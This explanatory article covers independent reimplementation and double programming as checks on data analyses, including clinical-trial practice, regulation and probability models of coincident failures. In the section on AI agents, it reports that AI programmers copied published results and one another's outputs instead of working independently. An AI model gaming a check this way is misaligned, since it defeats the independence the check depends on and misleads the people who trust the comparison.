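# Independent reimplementation and double programming as checks on AI-run analyses

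## What does it mean to check an analysis by writing it again?

In independent reimplementation, a second person or computer system checks a data analysis by writing it again from its description and the same data, without seeing the first program or its results. Someone then compares the two sets of numbers. This is routine in clinical trial statistics, where it is called double programming. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025), in *Does SDTM Validation Really Require Double Programming?*, say its purpose is independence, not duplication: two programmers each interpret the same instructions and raw data, and should arrive at the same datasets.

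A program with a mistake in it often still runs and prints a number that doesn't look wrong. If someone who has not seen that program writes another for the same analysis, they will probably not make the same slip, so the two numbers will differ and somebody will investigate. The argument is weaker for mistakes that come from unclear instructions or a habit both programmers share, because the second program may well repeat them.

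### Three checks on the same data

"Reproducing" an analysis can mean several things. The US National Academies, whose definitions appear in *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), use "replicability" for agreement between studies that each collected their own data, and "computational reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Writing new code for the same data fits neither definition. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) covers this case by dividing same-data checks into three types, which in plain words are rerunning, reimplementing and reanalysing.

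Rerunning means executing the original code on the original data. This reveals missing files, code that no longer works, and numbers in the article that the code does not produce. It does not expose a mistake in the code itself, because the same mistake is repeated. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026), teams of researchers examined 110 recent articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They regenerated the published results in 85% of cases but found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Not all of the errors affected the conclusions, but some were serious, including observations duplicated on a large scale, a treatment variable mislabelled for many or all observations, and an estimator other than the one the article described. The true share of studies with errors is probably higher, since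 many authors had not shared the raw data or the code that cleaned it.

In a reimplementation, the checker writes new code from the description of the analysis and runs it on the same data, without using the original code. (The category in Dreber and Johannesson's scheme is slightly wider and also includes cases where the checker lacks the original dataset.) A reversed inequality or a botched merge in the first program can then recur in the second only by coincidence. Reimplementing also tests the description, because if a competent reader cannot get the numbers from it, something is missing.

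Some of the teams in Brodeur's project rewrote an analysis in different statistical software. Of 23 such attempts, three found major differences and ten found minor ones. This is encouraging for the method, but the counts don't give an error rate, because the teams had the original code, most had chosen their own article, and a difference does not show which version was wrong. Dreber and Johannesson cite a case with worse results, in which researchers tried to recreate four prominent finance papers based on one field experiment. Judged by statistical significance, they recovered between 0% and 9% of the results.

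In a reanalysis, the analyst keeps the data and the question but deliberately changes the method, making other choices that an expert could defend, such as a different set of control variables, a different sample, or another way of measuring the outcome. When Brodeur's teams did this, 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant stayed significant in the same direction. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of these choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI systems run multiverse analyses of ten published studies, producing 1,755 estimates in all. For two of the ten, the published conclusion was not statistically significant under any combination that the systems rated valid.

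When a reanalysis produces a different number, it shows that the conclusion depends on a choice, and nobody has necessarily made a mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), for example, AI systems assigned different personas drew divergent, often opposing, conclusions from the same data and question, and 78% of their reports still passed review by a majority of independent human experts. In a reimplementation, the second programmer is supposed to make the same choices as the first, so a different number needs an explanation.

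All three checks start from the same data, so if a nurse misread the gauge, every version of the analysis will use the wrong reading, and only new measurements can help.

### Two programmers and one specification

Both programmers in a double-programmed analysis work from a specification, the written instructions for the analysis. In a clinical trial, the specification includes the statistical analysis plan, which sets out the methods, and a rule for computing each derived variable from the collected data. The production programmer writes the program whose results the company will report. The validating programmer, often called the quality control (QC) programmer in the industry, writes a second program to check the first. A person or an AI system can fill either role.

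How independent the second program is depends on how independently its programmer works. In *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a paper from a working group of the clinical-data association PHUSE, Finnemeyer and Phares acknowledge that validating programmers typically compare their work with the production results as they go. At worst, according to the paper, the programmers end up reverse-engineering those results, including any errors. AI systems take the same shortcut. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which AI programmers rewrite the analyses of social-science papers. In early versions, the programmers could access the published results and often copied them. Gao and Xiao saw AI analysts find and copy one another's outputs in trial runs. The check therefore needs information isolation, meaning technical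 or organisational barriers that keep the first program and its results from the validating programmer.

### When an AI agent writes the code

An AI agent here is a large language model with access to tools. It reads the data files, writes and runs code, looks at the output and revises until it has an answer. The user may never look at the code.

Failures in AI-run analyses are hard to catch because most of them are not obvious. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term silent error for a plausible but incorrect result that comes with no sign of failure. They examined 580 runs in which an existing data-analysis agent had scored zero on benchmark tasks, and in 405 of them the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result. In one, the task was to set two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined the tables without specifying how to match the rows, so it paired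 every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. With a description of the dataset and up to three attempts, the model got 77% of answers exactly right. About one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without an error message, typically in the unit or the shape of the answer. When an attempt failed, one version of the set-up told the model what had gone wrong and another only sent the request again, and both finished with 69 correct answers out of 90. This is about what one should expect, because a crash can help locate a fault in how a program runs but reveals very little about whether it computes the right quantity. Necula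 ran the model with its extended reasoning switched off, so a more careful configuration may make fewer errors.

The need for a second implementation grows as more analyses reach readers without anyone having written the code by hand. The price of one has fallen sharply. Finnemeyer and Phares put labour first among the drawbacks of double programming, because two programmers make the same thing. In *Evaluation of off the shelf agent based AI tool Claude Code*, Claude Code rebuilt a published economic model of a Swedish dementia-prevention programme within an hour, for less than $2, and its results came within 3% of the published ones. It worked from the published article, so this is better evidence about cost than about independence. Gao and Xiao paid $1,558 for 150 agents to test six hypotheses on stock-market data; the human study they used as a model took about 27 person-years. Yan and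 Zhang (2026), at the drug company Merck, describe a framework in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* in which AI agents write the validating program directly from the specification.

These figures cover only writing a second version. Somebody still has to find out why the two versions differ, which may take a lot of work even if writing the code took little.

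### One patient's blood pressure

A small example shows what the comparison can and cannot do. A patient in a trial has a blood pressure of 150 a week before treatment, 146 on the day of the first dose and 138 at week 12. The analysis must report the change from baseline, which is the week-12 reading minus a starting value. The specification defines the starting value as the "last value before treatment".

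One programmer takes this to mean the last reading taken on any day before treatment began, uses 150, and gets 138 − 150 = −12. The other assumes that the nurse measured the patient on the first day before giving the dose, uses 146, and gets 138 − 146 = −8. Each program follows the rule as its author read it. Comparing the results shows a difference of 4, which leads somebody to ask about it and find the ambiguity before the result is released.

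Real conventions differ in this way. A programming guide from the software company SAS sets baseline to the value at study day 1, which here gives 146, and adds that using the last non-missing value before the first dose would require more complex code. JMP's *Calculate baseline using*, a help page for a clinical-data package, describes a choice between the last and the mean of all readings that are flagged as baseline or come from before study day 1. If the 146 is flagged as baseline, the mean is 148 and the change becomes −10. *Macro %baseline*, the documentation of a reusable piece of SAS code, describes an option to compare dates with or without times. Without times, a program cannot determine whether a reading from the day of the first dose came before or after the dose.

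Any difference between the two outputs is a discrepancy, whether or not either program is wrong. To say more than that, one has to know the right answer. Suppose that the protocol, the document that lays down the trial's design, meant the reading of 150, so that the true change is −12. The possibilities then look like this:

| Production program | Validating program | Comparison | What has happened |
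|---|---|---|---|
| 150, so −12 | 150, so −12 | Agreement | Both are right |
| 146, so −8 | 150, so −12 | Discrepancy | The check has caught an error |
| 150, so −12 | 146, so −8 | Discrepancy | False alarm |
| 146, so −8 | 148, so −10 | Discrepancy | Both are wrong, and the check has still caught an error |
| 146, so −8 | 146, so −8 | Agreement | Matching error |

A coincident failure occurs when two implementations are both wrong on the same input or result, as in the last two rows. The check still works if the wrong answers differ. A matching error is a coincident failure in which the wrong answers are the same, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If both programs wrongly report −8, for example, the reviewer approves the result, and the wrong number goes into the report seeming more reliable than it did before the check.

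How often this happens depends on whether the two programmers fail independently. Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than independent errors would, and there is reason to expect correlated errors between AI systems. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, found that the tasks on which different models silently failed overlapped heavily, and that one model's repeated wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical. Having the same model write the analysis twice is therefore a poor substitute for using a different programmer.

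A false alarm is a discrepancy raised against a production result that is correct. In the table, it comes from a validating programmer who misread the rule, but a trivial format mismatch also causes one. Necula's first run of the Eurostat benchmark contained many false alarms. The scoring program required each country in a ranking to appear under the label "code" and each unit to be written in words, but neither requirement was in the model's instructions. The program therefore marked answers with the right figures in the right order as wrong, which made the model's measured accuracy in one condition 23 percentage points too low.

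The table gives the right answer, which nobody has in practice. A reviewer who sees −12 from one program and −8 from the other has to go back to the protocol, or to the people who wrote it, to learn which is correct. Kohler and colleagues had the same problem with a political-science dataset because the article did not explain how the data coded party membership. One agent took 100 to mean Democrats, and another took 200 to mean Democrats. Only the original study's code could show that the second agent was right.

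The value of a second implementation depends on what share of the production programmer's wrong results it exposes and what share of the correct ones it needlessly puts in doubt. Improving one can worsen the other. A validating programmer with a very different background is less likely to repeat a mistake in the production program, but more likely to misinterpret an ambiguous rule that the production programmer understood correctly.

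## How does double programming work in clinical trials, and is it required?

Companies convert trial data into two standard kinds of dataset before producing the tables in the final report, and a second programmer can rebuild the result at every step. No major regulator requires this double programming, but regulators do expect companies to check their statistical programs and keep evidence of the checks. Many companies use double programming to provide that evidence.

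### From the clinic to the table

Clinic staff enter a patient's blood pressure readings on the trial's data collection form: 150 a week before treatment, 146 on the first day and 138 at week 12. A programmer then converts the raw data into the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), a standard layout for everything the trial collected. According to Gupta and Sabat Stofsel, the programmer gives variables their standard names, units and codes, writes dates in one international format, and stacks the data vertically. The patient's readings become three rows in a vital signs dataset, but nobody has calculated the change in blood pressure yet.

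The production programmer calculates the change during the second conversion, to the Analysis Data Model (ADaM). They apply the "last value before treatment" rule, mark one row as the baseline and subtract its value from the week-12 reading to get −12. Another analysis dataset has one row per patient and records the patient's treatment and which analyses should include them. Another program combines the two datasets and prints a table of the average change in each treatment group. By then the −12 is one of perhaps several hundred values behind an average, and nobody reading the table could tell if it had been −8 instead.

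In the full version of double programming, the validating programmer repeats all of this. According to the American Statistical Association's *Good Analytical Practice* (2016), the industry generally does this for every dataset and refines the two programs until their outputs match. Companies often do the same for each table and figure.

The validating programmer may see the specification, the data, the protocol and empty table templates, but not the production program. Cytel, a company that provides statistical services for trials, also recommends reserving most standard tools for the production programmer. If both programmers used the same ready-made code, a fault in it would give them the same wrong number. Case and Huang (2024), in *Quality Assurance within Statistical Programming*, advise against writing the specification's rules as program code, because anyone could copy the code and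 get matching results.

What double programming can catch also depends on where the second program starts. The validating programmer might rewrite the program for the table but take the production programmer's analysis dataset as input. If that dataset contains −8 where it should contain −12, both tables will include the error and agree, because the second program checks the averaging but not the baseline. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, report that UK trial statisticians discussed where checking should begin at a workshop in 2018. It could begin when somebody extracts the raw data, when the team decides which patients belong in each analysis, or later, depending partly on whether the team was using programs it had already validated.

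When the outputs match, the team records the match. *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing* (Randall and Coar, 2020) describes a tracking sheet with an entry for every dataset, table, figure and listing. Each entry gives the source data, the names of both programs, who wrote each one and when, and the outcome of the check. If there was a problem, the entry also describes how the team resolved it.

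Copying numbers into the report by hand can introduce errors even when the original table is correct. Participants at the UK workshop considered it best practice to generate the report's tables directly from the statistical program, which rules out copying errors. Gamble and colleagues add that this can take longer to program and makes later changes harder, so some units will continue to paste their tables in and check them afterwards.

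### What regulators ask for

The main international rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry. According to the FDA Law Blog's *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted the main part of ICH's latest guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), with effect from 23 July 2025. British practice now follows the same text with some national annotations, as the MHRA's *Good clinical practice for clinical trials* explains. (The MHRA is the UK medicines regulator.)

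ICH expects a trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to ensure "appropriate and documented quality control of statistical programming and data analysis". The sponsor should be able to trace how it transformed the data, define in advance which patients each analysis will include, and keep its programming records, including those of the checks. Every output in the trial report should carry a date and time and be traceable to the program that produced it. The amount of checking should depend on the risk. The guideline's sections on quality control and statistical programming do not mention double programming.

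A 2012 MHRA guide gives more concrete examples of acceptable ways to validate statistical programs, which Gamble and colleagues reproduce. The first is independent programming. Another is to check the output in detail against the raw data and also review the code. A sponsor may also reuse code that it has already validated. The remaining examples are narrower checks of the statistical software's logs, newly derived variables, and the formulas in any spreadsheet used for analysis. Double programming is therefore one of several acceptable methods in the UK.

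Finnemeyer and Phares's working group reviewed guidance from ICH and from the American, European, British and Japanese regulators. It found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EMA both defer to ICH on validating a statistical analysis. The FDA's separate guidance on validating software and computer systems also sets principles without prescribing how to meet them. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel go further and write that the FDA encourages a risk-based approach to validating trial datasets. The FDA guidance that Randall and Coar cite on risk-based validation is about monitoring data collection. It supports the general idea of concentrating on what matters most, but it doesn't specify which tables to program twice.

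Finnemeyer and Phares condense this guidance into eight points. For example, programs must implement the analysis plan as intended, results must be reproducible, and somebody must be able to trace a result back through the code to the input data. The sponsor must also document its checks and review its program logs. A company can meet these requirements in several ways.

Double programming may have become the default partly because it is easy to show to an inspector. Finnemeyer and Phares say one reason for its popularity is that it gives a company ready evidence of traceability and reproducibility. Dutton explains on the blog of a clinical trials unit in Oxford that MHRA inspectors want to see that the unit validated its programs and stored the validation. These inspectors are not statistical assessors, although they can ask one to attend. It is easy to show them two programs and a comparison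 that found no differences, but much harder to demonstrate the quality of a code review.

### How common is it?

The best figures come from an October 2017 survey by Gamble and colleagues of the UK's 48 registered clinical trials units, which are mostly academic. Of the 31 units that replied, 24 (77%) reported in free-text answers that they used independent programming, ten used code review, and two had a second statistician rerun the existing code. Nearly all (97%) routinely validated the programs for a trial's final analysis, but only 57% did so for interim analyses, which a committee may use to decide whether a trial should continue.

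Most of the 24 units used independent programming mainly for the primary outcome, the measure on which a trial's main conclusion depends. A unit could therefore count as a user of the approach while checking most of its tables in some other way. Only three had considered the approach, or how widely to apply it, in a formal risk assessment. The survey is nine years old, and a third of the units contacted did not reply.

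Evidence from the drug industry is thinner. An internal survey reported by Finnemeyer and Phares covered programmers at pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies and the contractors that run their trials. It suggests that companies consistently apply "full quality control", the most thorough level of checking, to all datasets in the standard formats. For tables and figures, practice ranged from an independent review to three separately written programs. Finnemeyer and Phares do not give the number of respondents, so the survey shows what is usual but not what proportion of companies do it. Their group also ran a public survey through LinkedIn, which received 48 responses. The reported results concern changes people want. A quarter of respondents saw a need for more investment in tools and technology, and a fifth complained of mismatched processes and systems.

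### Which outputs need a second program?

PHUSE's *QC Workflow Optimisation*, the outline of the project that Finnemeyer and Phares lead, begins with the complaint that the checking process "has not changed in decades". It calls the overhead of double programming significant and widely acknowledged. Double programming also makes it harder for programmers to adopt Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

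Finnemeyer and Phares criticize double programming itself for three reasons. A second programmer adds cost. Validating programmers tend to check their work against the production results, and occasionally see the production code as well. Both programmers also rely on the same analysis plan, specification and source data, so a misunderstanding of any of these is hard to detect by comparing their outputs.

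Cost is a reason to do less double programming, but the other criticisms are better read as reasons to do it more carefully or to add a different kind of check. A colleague who reviews the code against the same specification is not obviously more likely than a second programmer to notice that the specification is wrong.

Randall and Coar are mainly concerned about wasted effort. They have seen teams spend hours or even days verifying derived variables that never appeared in a report. In their view, the first checks improve quality a lot, and further checks improve it less and less. They illustrate this with a curve based on professional experience rather than measurements.

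Another argument is that much of the code is now standard. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel write that up to 80% of SDTM datasets are standardised and that companies could automate them with minimal checking, but they cite no source for the figure. Although they call for moving beyond double programming, they accept that the remaining 20%, along with complex derived variables, still requires it. Gupta (2025), in *Is Double Programming Really Required For Validation?*, extends the argument to analysis datasets and final tables. The proposed replacement is software that uses AI to trace each variable from the specification through the code and back to the raw data. Such a trace could show that the program used the reading of 146 as the baseline, but somebody would still have to know that it should have used 150. Both authors have a commercial interest in replacing double programming. Sabat Stofsel is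 chief executive of Verisian, which sells an alternative, and Gupta advises an AI platform of the kind he recommends.

Defenders of double programming reply that no analysis is wholly standard. The American Statistical Association points out that programmers can carry out a complex derivation in different ways and get different results, that statistical software has many options, and that people make mistakes. Unusual data can also cause one of the programs to fail. Finnemeyer and Phares themselves note that programmers who start from a standard template usually modify it to fit the trial's protocol and data, and that the programs keep changing as data come in. Well-tested code for finding the baseline reading will return the wrong one if given the wrong date. Statisticians at the UK workshops also worried about colleagues reusing validated programs without thinking.

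Case and Huang, of the drug company Vertex, want to add a third program for the most important trials, nearly always the large late-stage ones that support an application for approval. After the datasets and tables have passed ordinary double programming in at least one dry run, a programmer from outside the project team produces the tables again directly from the raw data, without using the SDTM and ADaM datasets. If the first two programmers made the same mistake in one of those datasets, it does not carry over into the third program. The outside programmer may also question an interpretation that the project team takes for granted because its members talk every day. However, the study team briefs this programmer first and could pass on its own misunderstandings.

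Finnemeyer also works at Vertex, and the two positions are compatible. He and Phares still recommend full quality control for outputs where errors are both likely and serious. Randall and Coar say full independent reproduction is imperative for a trial's primary endpoint and key safety data. Nobody in this debate proposes only a quick review of a large trial's main result, except possibly Gupta, who would rely on traceability software. The disagreement is about the hundreds of less important outputs.

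### Matching the check to the risk

In a risk-based approach, the team chooses a check for each output based on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Randall and Coar suggest sorting outputs into low, moderate and high risk. Full reproduction is the most demanding check. A second person might instead review the code, compare the output with the source data by eye, or look for inconsistencies between tables. If a program has already passed its check and the team is only rerunning it on newer data, it may be enough to confirm that the data have the same structure and to read the log.

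Finnemeyer and Phares rate the likelihood and severity of errors separately. A simple table of side effects has a low likelihood of error, whereas a figure showing whether the drug works may involve complex calculations and can affect the regulator's decision. They put the dataset that lists each patient's treatment and analysis groups in the top category because every safety and efficacy result depends on it. They rate the vital signs analysis dataset medium on both scales. That seems right when blood pressure is only a safety measure, but in a trial of a blood pressure drug, the same dataset could produce the primary result and would then warrant a second program.

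Gamble and colleagues drew up their scheme with the UK trials units in two workshops, with 15 and 47 participants. An MHRA inspector attended the second and commented on the revised draft. The scheme divides statistical programs by purpose:

| Purpose of the program | Impact of an error | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning patients to treatments at random | Catastrophic | Testing in proportion to the complexity of the method |
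| Exploring the data | Minor | None |
| Complex checks for errors in the data | Moderate | A test on a modified dataset, to see whether the program raises the right queries |
| Deriving variables and analysis groups | Major | A second program if the rules are complex; otherwise a comparison with the raw data and a code review |
| Monitoring the trial while it runs | Major | A second program for safety and key decisions; lighter checks or none for the rest |
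| Interim and final analysis | Major or catastrophic | A second program for the primary outcome, safety and complex secondary outcomes; a second program or a code check for other secondary outcomes |

A team does not always need a second program, even when an error could be severe. A mistake in the random assignment could ruin a trial, but a team that uses standard commands or a previously validated program may only need to test whether the assignments follow the specification. For data checks, running the program on a modified dataset is a more direct test than writing it again, because the team knows in advance which problems the program should find.

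Gamble and colleagues accept that assessing the risk needs experienced statisticians and that some people will see it as more bureaucracy. Many of the units followed a simpler policy of double-programming the primary outcome and safety results in every trial. Gamble and colleagues consider this defensible because those results are the most likely to change clinical practice, but it can miss greater risks in complex derivations and important secondary outcomes. Risk ratings can also change during a trial. In Randall and Coar's example of reports to a safety monitoring committee, patients' medical histories may be important while the trial is still recruiting, and the endpoints need more careful checking towards the end.

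### The missing error counts

There appears to be no published count of the errors that double programming has caught or missed in real trials. Zheng, who examines the method's reliability in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, states that "there is no research on the topic". The paper offers a mathematical model and a simulation with assumed error rates, but no data from trials. Double programming's reputation as the gold standard rests on long use and professional judgement, as does the claim that lighter checks would work as well for less important outputs.

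Randall and Coar argue that a company can defend a risk-based system only if it has proof that the system works. A note that a program passed validation is not enough. They want teams to record who found each error, at what stage and by what method, what caused it, and, if routine checking missed it, why. They report no such data and warn that it would be imperfect, because staff may not log their mistakes if managers use the log to judge their performance, and the log would omit errors that nobody has found.

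Much of the data on discrepancies probably exists, since ICH expects sponsors to keep records of their checks. A count of discrepancies alone would not be very informative, because it would mix errors in the production program with false alarms and unclear specifications. Case and Huang ask their readers when a check last found every result correct at the first attempt. The question implies that discrepancies are common, but it doesn't show how many would have put a wrong number in a report.

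Vertex may have the most useful evidence on errors that double programming misses. Its third programmers start only after the study's outputs have passed double programming, and they log what they find. Any production error in that log is one that the first two programmers missed. Case and Huang do not say how many there have been.

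## How many errors should a second implementation catch?

Without error counts from real trials, the best guides are probability theory and experiments in which many people wrote the same program. They show that two programmers who never communicate still tend to make mistakes in the same places. A second implementation is still useful, but it catches fewer errors than each programmer's accuracy would suggest.

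### The share of errors that gets through

The comparison misses a production error only when there is a matching error, the same wrong answer from both programs. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

missed share = P(validating program wrong | production program wrong) × P(answers match | both wrong)

The share caught is one minus this.

The share of production errors that a second implementation catches depends on how often the validating programmer fails on the results that the production programmer also got wrong. That rate may be very different from the validating programmer's overall error rate. A validating programmer who gets 95% of results right can be expected to catch at least 95% of production errors only if the two programmers' mistakes are unrelated.

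The chance that two wrong answers match depends on the kind of result. A yes/no variable, such as whether a patient belongs in the safety analysis, has only one wrong value, so two programs that are both wrong must agree. An average blood pressure has many possible wrong values, so two unrelated slips will rarely produce the same number. If two programmers misread a rule in the same way, however, their results will still match. The calculations below assume the worst case, in which two wrong results always match. If only half of them matched, the share of errors missed would be half as large.

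Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, applies the same reasoning to a single fault in a program. The fault's "overlap ratio" is the proportion of its failures on which the other program gives the identical wrong output. Suppose testers run both programs on new random inputs and investigate every difference. Finding a fault with overlap ratio r then takes, on average, at most 1/(1 − r) times as many tests as it would if they knew every right answer. That is at most twice as many tests for a ratio of 0.5, and at most 50 times as many for a ratio of 0.98.

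A clinical trial has only one dataset, but the program repeats each derivation for every patient, and a mismatch for one patient is enough to start an investigation. Suppose a fault affects 20 patients and has an overlap ratio of 0.9. If matches are independent across patients, the chance that both programs agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Partial overlap is therefore less dangerous than it looks. When the ratio is 1, as when both programmers misread an ambiguous specification in the same way, having more patients does not make the fault easier to detect.

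### Comparing two programs is not voting among three

Most of the research on multiple versions concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. This suits a system that has to keep working, such as an aircraft's flight controls, while double programming suits work that can stop while people investigate a disagreement. Some control systems also stop when their versions disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a flap control system on the Airbus A310 that disconnects when its two programs differ by too much, and a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red.

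If two of three versions give different wrong answers, a voting system fails because there is no correct majority, but comparing the versions still exposes the error. This difference affects how to interpret the research.

Voting can also make results worse on a hard task. If 60% of programmers get a task wrong, at least two out of three will get it wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding more versions raises that figure. Comparing two programs would still catch 40% of the production errors, even if all the wrong answers matched.

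### Why independent programmers make the same mistakes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that errors can coincide even when the programmers have no contact. It models a large population of people who could write the program. For each task x, θ(x) is the proportion of them who would get it wrong, which measures how difficult the task is for that population.

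If somebody picks two programmers at random and gives them the same task, each fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². On any one task, their failures are independent. To get the rate of joint failure across all the tasks, one has to average θ², and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average unless all the values are equal:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

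E[θ] is the average difficulty, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between tasks. Assuming independence would give only the first term. The variance is never negative, so the true rate is at least that high, and it equals the first term only if every task is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens even though the coins do not influence each other, because a tail on one is evidence that the condition favours tails. Similarly, one programmer's failure is evidence that the task is hard.

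In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the rate at which the second program fails when the first has failed:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

If the two implementations give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, this is the share of errors that the second implementation misses. The second term can be much larger than the first when most tasks are easy and a few are hard.

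The model assumes that neither programmer learns anything from the other, so a validating programmer who looks at the production results will catch fewer errors than the formula implies. The model is also hard to apply to a particular project, because estimating θ for a derivation would require many independently written programs for it, and a trial has only two.

### A thousand derivations

In an invented analysis with 1,000 derivations, θ is 0.01 for 900 of them, meaning that one programmer in a hundred would make a mistake. For the other 100, which might involve partial dates or awkward rules about missing visits, θ is 0.41. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, so the production programmer can expect to get 50 derivations wrong.

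If their errors were independent, both programmers would fail on 0.05² = 0.0025 of the derivations, or 2.5 in 1,000. Under the model, they would both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, or 16.9 in 1,000. The table compares the two cases, again assuming that whenever both programmers fail, their results match.

| Expected number out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
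| Production errors | 50 | 50 |
| Production errors caught | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Production errors missed | 2.5 | 16.9 |
| False alarms | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Results on which the programs agree | 905 | 933.8 |
| Share of agreeing results that are wrong | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Uneven difficulty cuts the share of production errors caught from 95% to 66%. A result both implementations agree on is still more trustworthy than an unchecked one, since 5% of production results were wrong. But it is about six times as likely to be wrong as it would be if errors were independent.

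The comparison also finds fewer discrepancies when it misses more errors. It finds 66 when difficulty is uneven and 95 when errors are independent, because uneven difficulty makes more of the programmers' mistakes coincide. Once the programmers have correctly resolved every discrepancy, the only remaining errors are ones they share, which comparing the programs again will not find.

Of the 16.9 missed errors, 16.8 are in the 100 hard derivations, so any extra checking should go there, provided somebody can tell which ones are hard.

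### Choosing a programmer who finds different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programmers from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

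The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if each method is good at what the other is bad at. The programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the invented analysis, suppose that the validating programmer finds a different 100 derivations hard, with the same two values of θ. Both programmers then fail on 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.41 = 0.0009 of the derivations. The comparison misses 1.8% of the production errors, compared with 33.8% when the hard derivations were the same. If half of the hard derivations are common to both programmers, it misses 17.8%. Both programmers have the same average error rate in all three cases.

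A less accurate validating programmer can be a better check. Such a programmer might get 10% of derivations wrong, twice the production programmer's rate, but make mistakes equally often on easy and hard derivations. They would then miss only 10% of the production errors. But they would also raise 95 false alarms instead of 33, and each one takes time to investigate and could lead somebody to "correct" a result that was right.

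A manager can't use the formula to find such a programmer. Using another programming language might prevent errors caused by the first language's quirks, but it won't help with a calculation that confuses people in any language. Managers can choose a different method, but they can't guarantee that it will make different tasks difficult.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random test cases.

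The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust. A program had to produce 241 yes/no values for each case, and it failed if any of them was wrong or if it crashed. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases.

At least two programs failed on the same case in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In two of the cases, eight programs failed. An early analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so differences between the universities did not prevent shared failures.

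The paper's failure counts also show that a second program would have been a useful check, even though the programs clearly did not fail independently. Across all pairs with one program from each university, the second program failed on between 1% and 3% of the cases where the first had failed, depending on which university's program came first. That is about 30 times the rate expected under independence, but comparing the two programs' outputs would still have exposed at least 97% of the first program's failures on average.

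Some pairs did much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on the same 323. If the Irvine program had been the check, it would have caught the Virginia program's errors only where the two produced different wrong values, so it might have caught none.

These percentages do not carry over directly to clinical programming. The 200 test cases had already removed the obvious mistakes, so the programs failed less than once in a thousand cases on average. A trial analysis has no known right answers to test against, so its programs may contain more mistakes of every kind. The experiment is better evidence that coincident failures happen than of how common they are in statistical work.

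### What the programmers got wrong

The researchers found 45 faults, roughly half of which involved more than one program. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases. The same misconception can therefore have different effects in different programs.

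Other students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot one of the two possible arrangements. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. Used as a check, the first program would not reveal this fault in the second, but the second would expose at least 84% of the first's failures. How much a second program catches can therefore depend on which of the two is being checked.

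Knight later reported that faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare. More often, two faults caused the same wrong output on some inputs and separate failures on others. A comparison over many patients has a good chance of exposing faults that overlap only partly in this way.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults more closely and found that some programs had failed together because of mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the code. Two programs can therefore fail on the same input even if their programmers made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this puzzled them until they realised that the connection was in what the programs computed for a given input, not in the particular faulty lines.

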